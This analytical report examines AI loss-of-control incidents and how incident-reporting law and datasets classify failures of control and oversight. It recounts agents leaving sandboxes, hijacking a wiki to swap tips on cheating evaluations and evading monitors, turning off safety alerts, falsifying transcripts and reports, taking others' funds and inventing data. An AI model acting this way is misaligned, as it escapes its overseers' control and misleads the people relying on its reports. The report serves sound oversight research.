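OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, as a message board from 11 May to 2 July 2026. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, while other reports give about 18,000 posts. The agents exchanged tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

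Control failed because the agents posted on a site they only had permission to read, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. It is less certain whether oversight failed. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that employees had noticed and shut the agents down. If so, the company knew by about 2 July, and the Code's deadlines would have expired on 7 July for a cybersecurity breach and on 17 July for serious harm. OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September, after Reuters had reported it.

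News reports conflict on whether OpenAI also told the Commission. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said on 7 September that it had, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident. Swissinfo quotes Regnier as confirming "an incident report" without specifying which incident it concerned, so journalists may have understood him differently. Even a confirmed report would not prove that the law required one, because a company can report out of caution.

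Any obligation to report would depend partly on which models were involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 begin when a provider places a model on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal one that OpenAI had never released, and nobody has said publicly whether the agents on the wiki also used unreleased models. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing. This is a serious gap because nearly all the incidents in Bouke's audit occurred outside deployment, although some of the models being tested were already on sale. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

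The requirement of harm is a second obstacle. Nobody died or fell ill, a dormant wiki is not critical infrastructure, and there is no obvious breach of anyone's fundamental rights. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, classes the takeover as harm to property. That reasonably describes thousands of unwanted edits, but it would be hard to show that the harm was serious because moderators could delete the pages.

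The case for reporting is stronger under the Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches. Swissinfo reports that some agents tried to exploit security flaws in the wiki, and The Brussels Times reports that they deceived its security systems. But anyone could edit the wiki, so most of the posting involved no break-in. OpenAI treated the episode as misalignment, meaning its systems had failed to follow human intentions, and handled only the Hugging Face breach as a security incident.

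On the public evidence, the EU rules probably did not require a report unless the attempted exploits amounted to a serious breach. The Next Web similarly says that the European rules do not cover misalignment without a security incident or measurable harm. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI called it "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. Given this gap, OpenAI's position was reasonable, even though the company had already signed a code with reporting deadlines. OpenAI published its own reporting framework in mid-September.

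American law would probably not have required a report either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. Agents that teach one another to avoid monitors may well be deceiving their developer, but the fact that they took over a wiki is weak evidence of a risk to more than 50 lives.

### Three incidents at a waterworks

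Suppose a developer sells an agent that controls the chlorine in a town's drinking water. The agent runs on the developer's own frontier model, which is on the EU market, and it counts as a high-risk system. Three different things go wrong:

- **Caught overdose.** The agent exceeds its permitted chlorine level. An engineer sees this and corrects it before any water leaves the plant.
- **Missing logs.** The agent doses the water correctly for a month, but a software fault discards all its logs.
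- **Hidden overdose.** The agent exceeds the permitted level and falsifies the readings. Twenty people need hospital treatment for burns to the throat before anyone finds out.

The table shows which incidents the developer would have to report if each law were in force.

| Law | Caught overdose | Missing logs | Hidden overdose |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Yes, within 15 days |
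| New York, RAISE as passed in 2025 | Possibly | Probably not | Very probably, within 72 hours |
| New York, RAISE as amended | No | No | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | No | Yes, within 72 hours or sooner |
| EU, Article 73 | No | No, though it may breach Article 12 | Yes, within 15 days |
| EU, Article 55 and the Code | No | No | Yes, within 15 days |

The hidden overdose is reportable because it injured people. The American answers also depend on it counting as a loss of control, which it seems to. If engineers had watched the whole event and been unable to stop it, every answer in that column would probably be the same, so a count of these reports would be a poor measure of how often agents evade observation. The deadlines start at discovery or awareness of the incident, so an agent that hides an injury also delays the report, as an unnoticed monitoring failure does on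 the power grid.

Concealment could make an incident reportable even if nobody were hurt. If the agent falsified the readings but an engineer discovered the overdose before anyone drank the water, the EU rules would still not require a report. The three American laws might, because the agent would have deceived people to defeat monitoring, and a poisoned water supply could injure far more than 50 people. But a lawyer could object that the definition requires the agent to deceive "the frontier developer", whereas this one deceived the waterworks.

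### Whether harmless failures should be reportable

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a debate about whether mandatory reporting should extend to all incidents and near misses. Supporters argue that harms can seem insignificant individually but be severe in total. Opponents can point to the burden on companies and on the officials who would have to read the reports. That burden could be heavy if every out-of-scope attempt had to be reported, since the wiki alone might generate thousands of reports.

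Arnold and Llerena propose a compromise in which a company would have to report any loss of control or deception, even if it caused no harm. The company might also have to report other events that reveal unexpected capabilities or failures of safety measures. It could send a brief notice first and the details later, and group less urgent events into periodic reports. The proposal would cover the caught overdose and probably the wiki. It would cover the missing logs only if officials treated the loss of monitoring as a safety failure, so a rule would need to mention loss of monitoring explicitly.

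Regulators can also ask for information that no incident report contains. The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and its formal requests to developers cover security, external evaluation and monitoring. Constantin reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, so the AI Office asks about containment separately from monitoring. According to Euronews, OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after the AI Office decided that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Such requests can reveal weaknesses before anyone is hurt, but officials have to know or suspect enough to make them.

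## How AI incident datasets score the two failures

Companies rarely have to report harmless failures of control or oversight, so researchers who study them collect incidents themselves from developers' documents, news stories and users' posts. METR's catalogue of agents that acted against their users' intentions comes closest to distinguishing the two failures, because it gives each incident separate scores for overreach and deception.

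### METR's scores for overreach and deception

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines the overreach score as how far the agent knowingly went beyond its user's intended scope, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. The deception score covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection, such as lying to users, erasing evidence or choosing a method because it was harder to detect.

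METR divides each score into four tiers, based on the oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then sets the exact score within the tier. For overreach, it estimates how difficult a person would have found the same feat, and for deception, how difficult reliable detection would have been.

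Using a model as the grader makes it easy to rescore the whole catalogue whenever METR adds cases. But seven of the incidents come from the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) for Anthropic's Opus 4.7, so the grader was presumably scoring some of its own behavior.

A version of the catalogue from before the July 2026 incidents lists 44 cases:

| Source | Incidents |
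|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations of models' capabilities | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| A blog post by OpenAI | 3 |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 |

METR chose the 18 cases from a larger pool, after a quick review, because they were the most interesting. It had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. It also left out evaluations designed to provoke misconduct. Nearly half the cases come from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes as well as how its models behave. The catalogue therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents behave in these ways.

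Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

METR first collected these cases for a wider study, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored the models. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment would be a failure of both control and oversight. METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very robust.

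### Why deception is not the same as unobservability

According to METR, routine monitoring could have caught every incident in the catalogue, including the 25 that involved deception. This is possible because an agent can lie to its user while its log remains accurate. If the invoice agent pays €5,000 and tells the manager it paid €500, anyone who reads the log or the bank statement can still see the real amount.

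Oversight can also fail when the agent is honest, for example if a software fault discards its log and its actions can't be observed. A deception score doesn't capture this because it describes the agent's conduct, while a failure of oversight depends on what the responsible humans saw and when. METR's tiers don't record this either, because they measure how much oversight would have been enough, not how much there was. An incident in the lowest tier for deception could still have gone unnoticed for months. To score oversight as well, METR would need to record what monitoring was in place and the date somebody first noticed the incident.

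METR also said that monitoring could catch the incidents "if applied", but monitoring is uneven in practice. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Because current models needed to reason in writing on hard tasks, METR thought they would find the same feat very hard, but this holds only while their written reasoning stays informative.

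The finding that no agent had tampered effectively with its logs probably no longer holds. In August, outside researchers reported that a small share of OpenAI's transcripts contained successfully falsified tool calls. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* also describes agents that explored ways to alter or conceal parts of their activity, and reports that OpenAI disclosed six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September.

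### Schemes that grade danger

Three other schemes classify loss of control by how dangerous it is or how people should respond. Stix and colleagues grade it by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). They derived three degrees from 12 scenarios in the literature, which they plotted using economic impact as a proxy. The mildest degree, deviation, ends at the economic threshold US agencies use for national-level events, and the most severe is human extinction.

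Most incidents that agents have caused so far would presumably count as deviations, so the scheme can do little to sort them. Observation matters only indirectly, because harm that nobody sees is harder to interrupt and therefore more persistent. The same is true of harm that people can see but cannot stop.

The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels describe the overall state of the evidence. At level 1, signs of loss of control appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 adds isolated incidents in real use, level 3 adds consistent patterns across deployments, and level 4 adds widespread incidents. At level 5, the means of control are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures don't work.

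In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology applied the scheme to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, and put them at level 2. The British case worried its analysts most. An agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. The analysts identified three indicators (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), and that many in a single case is one of the listed signs of level 4. They may have wanted to see the other signs too, such as widespread incidents, but the summary of the levels is unclear on whether level 4 requires them. Another analyst could have argued for level 3, since the same pattern appeared at several organisations.

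None of these incidents had real-time monitoring. The institute treats the lack of monitoring as one of the conditions that made them possible, along with disabled safety classifiers and a route to the internet. It does not rate oversight separately.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) covers only catastrophes, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. He divides the extremely costly cases into adversarial ones, where an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental ones, where interactions between systems or people's dependence on them cause the loss of control. He intends this division to guide the response. He recommends escalating measures against an adversary because it adapts, while an accident may end as soon as an automatic circuit breaker separates the systems involved. Each kind has three severity classes.

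He excludes detection from his framework, though one of his examples of accidental loss of control is a group of AI systems that interact too fast for humans to oversee. The exclusion is defensible for a planner, since a catastrophe may be easier to notice than a minor incident. The framework is of little use for everyday incidents. It would exclude the Hugging Face breach because people regained control without extreme cost, and dividing incidents into adversarial and accidental would raise the familiar dispute about intent.

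### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for incidents in posts on X. Its method, described in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), was to search for posts that mention AI together with misconduct or alarm and include an image or a link to a shared chat. Two language models then filtered the results from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

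| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that a cheap model judged possibly relevant | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates | 698 |

A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks like "misalignment and/or covertness", and mundane explanations must be less plausible. Misalignment overlaps with failures of control, and covertness overlaps with concealment. Because either is enough for a 5, the total of 698 does not show how many agents overstepped, how many hid something, or how many did both.

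One incident scored 8, higher than any other. An agent published a blog post shaming a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library, after he rejected its code. The post was manipulative and went beyond the agent's instructions, but nothing about it was hidden.

The total also depends heavily on the cut-off score. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum of 6 would have left 182. The researchers exclude experiments, so the 18 cases from METR's own evaluations would not qualify.

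The monthly count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, possibly relevant posts rose 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI rose 1.3-fold, so more talk about AI is unlikely to explain the whole rise. However, neither comparison measures how many people had started using agents, and more agents would produce more incidents even if each behaved as well as before.

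Later figures suggest an uneven trend. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July, almost double June's total. Since 319 incidents were recorded in the month to 12 March, the monthly count must have fallen considerably by June, unless the Observatory changed its method.

Datasets also differ in what they count as one event. The OECD's AI-generated entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), records the Observatory's July total of more than 300 cases as a single incident. The OECD's monitor sorts events into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it might. The entry has no separate codes for overstepping and concealment.

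### A taxonomy of 695 failures

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026), a taxonomy from Carnegie Mellon University, contains the most detailed coding. Wang, Zhu and colleagues started from two public repositories of AI incidents, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, which rely largely on news reports. They kept 695 incidents in which a deployed agent caused an actual failure or harm to people who used or encountered it. They sorted the failures into 12 modes and gave each incident every mode that its sources supported.

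Seven of the modes concern control or oversight. Wang and colleagues also coded each case's autonomy as high when the agent takes the lead or low when a person takes part in each step. Their low-autonomy cases include many chatbots, so the high-autonomy column better represents agents in the usual sense.

| Mode | All incidents | High autonomy | Closest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary violation: the agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 91 | Control |
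| Insufficient control: users can't easily pause or constrain it | 81 | 36 | Control |
| Overextension of authority: permissions spread beyond their purpose | 44 | 28 | Control |
| Intervention failure: an attempt to stop it does not work | 42 | 17 | Control |
| Failure goes undetected: nobody notices an error before it has effects | 152 | 38 | Oversight |
| No timely intervention: people see the failure too late to stop it | 60 | 54 | Usually oversight |
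| Limited visibility: users can't tell what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 | Oversight |

This scheme is the only one of the six with separate codes for what people could see and what they could stop. Its codes also cover several kinds of control failure. Wang and colleagues classify the deletion of Summer Yue's emails as intervention failure, and the Amazon outage as overextension of authority, because the coding tool had inherited an engineer's elevated access.

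"No timely intervention" is the hardest mode to assign to one of the two failures. A coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Someone watching the screen would have seen the deletion but could hardly have reacted. It was a failure of oversight because nobody observed it in time to act, and also a failure of control because the agent had gone beyond a routine task. Better alerts would have been useless at that speed. A narrower access token would have helped more, since the agent's token had been issued for managing domain names but also allowed it to delete data.

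The 12 modes were assigned 1,142 times in total, or about 1.6 per incident. As with MITRE's labels, the totals don't show how much the modes overlap. Anywhere from 0 to 152 incidents could be both boundary violations and undetected failures.

### Three payments under six schemes

Three versions of the invoice agent's work show how each scheme would treat an action that was authorised but unseen. In the first, the agent correctly pays €300 and no one reads the notice. In the second, it knowingly breaks its limit and pays €5,000, but the manager reads the notice and recalls the money. In the third, it pays €5,000 but reports €500, and the money is gone before she finds out.

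| Scheme | €300, notice unread | €5,000, seen and recalled | €5,000, falsely reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Not listed | Overreach | Overreach and deception |
| Stix and colleagues | Not loss of control | Deviation at most | Deviation |
| Institute for Security and Technology | No indicator | No clear indicator | Deception |
| Gruetzemacher | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme | Outside the scheme |
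| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Not counted | Counted if she posts convincing evidence | Counted if she posts convincing evidence |
| Wang and colleagues | Excluded, as nothing went wrong | Boundary violation, if a repository lists it | Boundary violation and undetected failure, if a repository lists it |

None of these datasets would record the first payment. Wang and colleagues have a suitable code, "limited visibility", but they apply it only after a failure or harm. The Observatory might count a correct payment if the agent had tried to hide it, since covertness alone can be enough, but here the agent sent its notice as instructed.

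Power companies report a loss of monitoring once it has lasted half an hour, even if there is no outage. An AI dataset could similarly count the periods in which an operator had no working view of its agents, which would be more practical than recording every correct payment that no one read.

### How far coders agree

Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

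κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of cases on which two coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The correction for chance matters most for rare labels. If two coders each applied "limited visibility" to a random 5% of incidents, they would agree on 90.5% of them, mostly because both left the label off. Two coders who used the label at that rate and agreed on 95% of incidents would have a kappa of only (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47.

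| Dataset | What two raters judged | Cases | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether to include an incident | 50 | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues | Failure modes | 139 | 0.74–0.93 |
| Wang and colleagues | High or low autonomy | 139 | 0.95 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Score out of 9, two humans | 52 | 0.70 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Score out of 9, Opus 4.6 and the human consensus | 52 | 0.77 |

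The high agreement between Wang and colleagues' two coders suggests that people can code visibility and control separately and consistently. But the coders had also developed the codebook, through more than sixteen rounds of revision, so newcomers might agree less. Limited visibility is also rare, so a sample of 139 would contain only about eight cases.

The Observatory used a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in score more than small ones. Its 0.77 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tested nine models on the same 52 posts and kept the best. They also chose those posts to include examples of every behaviour, whereas only about one post in 200 qualified in the real stream. With 183,420 posts to score, a model that wrongly accepted one in 400 would add about 460 false reports, roughly half of the 895 that were actually accepted.

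METR's catalogue page gives no figure for agreement between its grader and human raters, and the Institute for Security and Technology published no second rating of the summer's incidents. Stix et al. and Gruetzemacher sorted scenarios rather than incidents, so agreement between raters is hardly an issue for them.

High agreement does not make a code correct, since two coders can draw the same wrong conclusion from the same incomplete news story. Wang and colleagues found that neither repository records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, or whether there was a checkpoint where a person could have stepped in. Bouke's coders also had trouble with missing facts when they audited incident reports.

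### Incidents that nobody notices

An incident that nobody notices can't enter any of these datasets. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) explains that the Observatory can record an incident only if a user notices it, recognises that it matters and posts about it. Most of this year's posts came from software developers, who are probably better than other users at spotting an agent's misconduct. The Observatory thinks its total for 2026, more than 1,600 by late summer, is an underestimate.

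Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that repositories based on news tend to miss technical incidents without a victim, because journalists prefer incidents that are novel, emotive or measurably harmful. METR depends on what companies choose to disclose. In its risk study, it let companies withdraw silently and remove private information, and it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions.

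This selection can make agents look better observed than they are. In the 695 incidents, failures went undetected in 25% of low-autonomy cases (114 of 453) but only 16% of high-autonomy cases (38 of 242). Even the "undetected" failures in the data were detected later, so the difference does not show that people watch autonomous agents more closely. Any reader can find a false quotation in a published report, but an agent's unauthorised login may leave no public trace. Wang and colleagues rightly decline to draw conclusions from such differences.

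They tested how much of the public record their search had missed. Of 280 sampled repository entries that the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study. If the same share holds for all 2,775 such entries, they missed about 230 incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the total.

The repositories are also incomplete. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and only six appeared in both. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. If the repositories had collected incidents independently, the estimated total would be 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53, of which the two together list 30. The true number is probably higher, because a famous incident is likely to appear in both, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. The estimate also excludes incidents that could not have become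 public, such as those their operators never noticed.

Warning levels have the same weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology defines level 0 as normal operation with no observed indicators, so a company that monitored nothing would appear to be at level 0. Verma (2026), an analyst at the institute, argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

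Developers can avoid part of the problem by searching all their stored runs, whether or not anyone has complained. Such a search also supplies the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate and which none of the six schemes has. Anthropic's first review, for example, gives a rate of about four runs with break-ins per 100,000, though this is too low because the search missed an incident.

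## Incidents that fall between the two categories

Many incidents that people do notice are mixed cases, which meet both tests or meet one only because of the other. The office's invoice agent, with its €500 limit, illustrates the main kinds.

| Kind of case | What happens in the office | Control | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach recorded but unread | The agent pays €5,000, and an accurate notice sits in a mailbox that nobody opens. | Failed | Failed |
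| Overreach seen too late | The agent pays €5,000, and the manager reads the notice an hour after the bank's deadline for recalling money. | Failed | Failed |
| Authorised work falsely reported | The agent pays a €300 invoice on Thursday and reports that it paid on Monday. | Held for the payment, arguably failed for the notice | Failed |
| One act that exceeds scope and hides it | The agent switches off its own payment notices. | Failed | Failed because control failed |
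| Approval without understanding | The agent asks to "run script 14". The manager agrees, and the script pays €5,000. | Failed | Failed |
| Joint conduct | Ten agents each pay €500 towards the same €5,000 invoice. | Depends on whether the limit applied to the group | Failed if nobody adds up the payments |
| Harmful plan never carried out | The agent writes a script that would pay €5,000 and never runs it. | Depends on how far it got | Depends on whether anyone could see the script in time |

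When an agent oversteps its limits and nobody reads the log, the incident becomes a case of late detection once somebody does. A Vietnamese news article, *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, describes an OpenAI model that needed tokens on a cryptocurrency test network and took them from a stranger's wallet on 26 June. The model left this out of its final report. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 91 days later, when it extended its monitoring to old logs.

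Logs that nobody reads need a different repair from logs that someone reads too late, because the first require a reviewer and the second require faster alerts. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two incidents "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them. That description does not separate the delay in detection from the delay in disclosure.

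### False reports and shared actions

When an agent reports its work falsely, the work and the report need to be assessed separately. In the office case, the €300 payment was within scope. The false notice is harder to classify, because sending notices is part of the agent's job and a wrong one could just be bad work. But the manager asked for notices so that she would know what the agent had paid. If the correct date was in the agent's context when it wrote the notice, the agent defeated the purpose of her instruction, and it makes sense to record a failure of control as well as concealment.

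IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) lists two cases that show the difference between failures of control and failures of oversight. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model included instructions to conceal mistakes in the summaries they used to continue long tasks. Some of these instructions were to invent missing historical data without telling the user. The underlying tasks may have been legitimate. In the other case, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used an exposed access key without authorisation. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source the user had asked for. Using the key was overreach, and inventing the figures was a separate act that misled the user.

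A single act can also cause failures of both control and oversight. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that agents working on two internal coding tasks weakened and turned off alerts in OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour. Oversight failed only because the agents had gone beyond their scope. The right fix is to prevent agents from changing the alerts, since they could switch off a better alert too.

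### Approval, joint conduct and unfinished plans

When a person approves an action, an assessor has to establish what she approved. If the agent's request names the supplier and the €5,000 payment, and a manager clicks "yes" without reading it, she has authorised the payment, so oversight failed but control did not. If the request is only to "run script 14", which makes the payment, she has not meaningfully agreed to pay €5,000. Agency law gives a similar result, because a clerk's authority depends on what he can reasonably believe his employer wants. A record of approvals therefore needs to include the text the person saw as well as her answer.

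Joint conduct is difficult to classify when the operator has set limits only for individual agents. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, its agents built their first message board in May 2026 using shared credentials that the company had given them, without exploiting any flaw. A single note might look like ordinary use of a storage system, but together the notes connected runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. An operator with many agents needs group limits against which to check their joint behaviour.

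The German wiki is a less clear-cut example, because the agents had permission only to read it, so every post exceeded that permission. The scale still mattered. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Someone checking one agent's activity might have seen a few harmless edits and missed the takeover.

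Unfinished plans differ in how far the agent got. Reasoning about a harmful plan is not a failure of control by itself, because the agent has not yet acted. Writing a script is an action, and it counts as an early out-of-scope attempt if the script targets something outside the scope. Issuing a command goes further. OpenAI describes a model that issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill in its computing environment. The command timed out and had no effect, but the agent had completed its part of the attempt.

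An agent can also drop a plan for reasons that do not involve people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an agent in the Hugging Face incident that considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It consulted the other agents and gave up the idea when one of them objected. No email caused harm, but this is not evidence of human control, since no human took part in the decision.

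### Four rules for labelling a mixed case

An incident database can label a mixed case by the failure that began first, the failure that most directly caused the harm, or the more serious failure, or it can apply both labels. Applying both labels gives the same result for each of the cases below, but the other three rules give different results.

| Case | First failure | Most direct cause | Most serious failure |
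|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opens the notices from March onwards. From April the agent makes ten weekly payments of €5,000, each final within minutes. | Oversight | Control | Oversight |
| The agent makes one €5,000 payment, which the supplier would refund within 30 days. A mail fault loses the notice, and the deadline passes. | Control | Oversight | No clear answer |
| The log fails for one day. On that day the agent makes a €5,000 payment, final within minutes. | Oversight | Control | Control |

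A database of these three cases would contain two failures of oversight under the first-failure rule, but only one under the direct-cause rule.

Labelling mixed incidents by the first failure tends to classify them as failures of oversight, because a gap in monitoring often exists long before an agent does anything wrong. This rule still looks objective, because it needs only dates. Labelling by the most direct cause tends to classify them as failures of control, because the harm usually comes from what the agent did and not from anyone's failure to watch it.

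If coders label an incident by its more serious failure, the label depends on how they measure seriousness. In the case of the ten payments, reading the first notice promptly would have saved €45,000 of the €50,000, which is a good reason to label this a failure of oversight. However, a working payment limit would have saved all of it. Two careful coders could therefore agree on the facts and still choose different labels.

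Coders can avoid these choices by using both labels, just as aviation investigators can assign multiple categories when an engine failure leads to a loss of control. But two labels don't show how the failures were related, and a coder could apply "oversight" to almost any overreach that people discovered later than they would have liked.

### A procedure for mixed cases

The following procedure combines tests that researchers and regulators use separately and adds two counterfactual questions, about what would have happened if one thing had been different.

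1. **Fix the scope.** Write down what the operator allowed, including any limits on a group of agents, before considering how much harm resulted.
2. **Build two timelines.** One lists what the agent did. The other lists what the responsible people knew and when, with a separate entry for each organisation.
3. **Score each test.** For control, record out-of-scope attempts, out-of-scope effects and the response to any stop order. For oversight, apply the five observation questions. Enter "unknown" where the evidence runs out.
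4. **Ask whether timely sight would have let people stop it.** Assume that a responsible person saw the conduct as it began and had the tools that were available at the time.
5. **Ask whether the missing sight would have mattered had the agent stayed in scope.** Assume that the same gap in observation existed but the agent did only what its operator allowed.

The answers to the last two questions indicate which repairs would help.

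| Would timely sight have let people stop it? | Would the missing sight have mattered in scope? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both failures need repair, each for its own reasons. |
| Yes | No | Better observation would have limited the harm, but so would a barrier that kept the agent in scope. |
| No | Yes | Only a barrier would have prevented the overreach. Observation needs repair for a different reason. |
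| No | No | A barrier is the main repair. Better observation would mostly have helped the investigation afterwards. |

The timelines should come from primary reports wherever possible, because secondary accounts of the same incident conflict. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that OpenAI's agents hacked through systems for two months "without anyone realizing", but OpenAI's report records sightings by staff in May and June. Another article in the same newspaper says that about one in five agents tried to tamper with their records, but METR found that at least 20% expressed clear interest in tampering.

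Even primary reports may cover only one of the timelines. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR thinks investigators should establish, such as which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it deceived anyone. These questions mainly concern the agent, so an assessor judging oversight also has to find out what the staff knew.

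### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The scope of the agents' task was fairly clear. They were to attack a specified target through a specified flaw, in an environment that OpenAI intended to isolate them from the internet and from one another. METR found that agents often recognised that they were exceeding this scope. One reasoned that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems.

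The timelines below follow OpenAI's report, in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents in an internal software repository. | The report mentions no sighting. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the repository. | At about this time, an internal team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
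| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator access to the repository. | An alert leads responders to the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the repository unavailable. | Responders find the administrator-level break-in and rebuild the repository. Evaluations resume on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. | The report mentions no sighting. |
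| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | The report mentions no sighting. |
| 19–20 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems. | An alert about this leads staff to stop the runs and, a day later, to connect them with Hugging Face. |

Control failed repeatedly, because the agents kept leaving their scope. Responders also took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, from the decisive alert at 12:03 on 19 July until 17:37, and they shut down a remaining version of the model ten days after that. METR found that many agents had already stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July, for reasons it could not determine. This stop should not count as successful control without evidence that somebody ordered it.

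Oversight is harder to score because it changed over time. In May and June, some employees saw important parts of the conduct, so the main failure was in how the company responded. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board's existence and significance. Resuming evaluations on 7 July was approval without understanding. From 8 July until the alert on 19 July, no responsible person appears to have seen what the agents were doing, which is a failure of oversight in the narrow sense.

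Concealment does not seem to have caused that failure. METR found that agents tampered with their transcripts mainly to fool an automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved their tasks. It found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to evade human reviewers. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion, but it says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, while METR found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The two organizations may be referring to different logs, and an assessor would need to find out which ones OpenAI's monitors relied on.

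METR's reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, so they could have missed subtle deception of humans.

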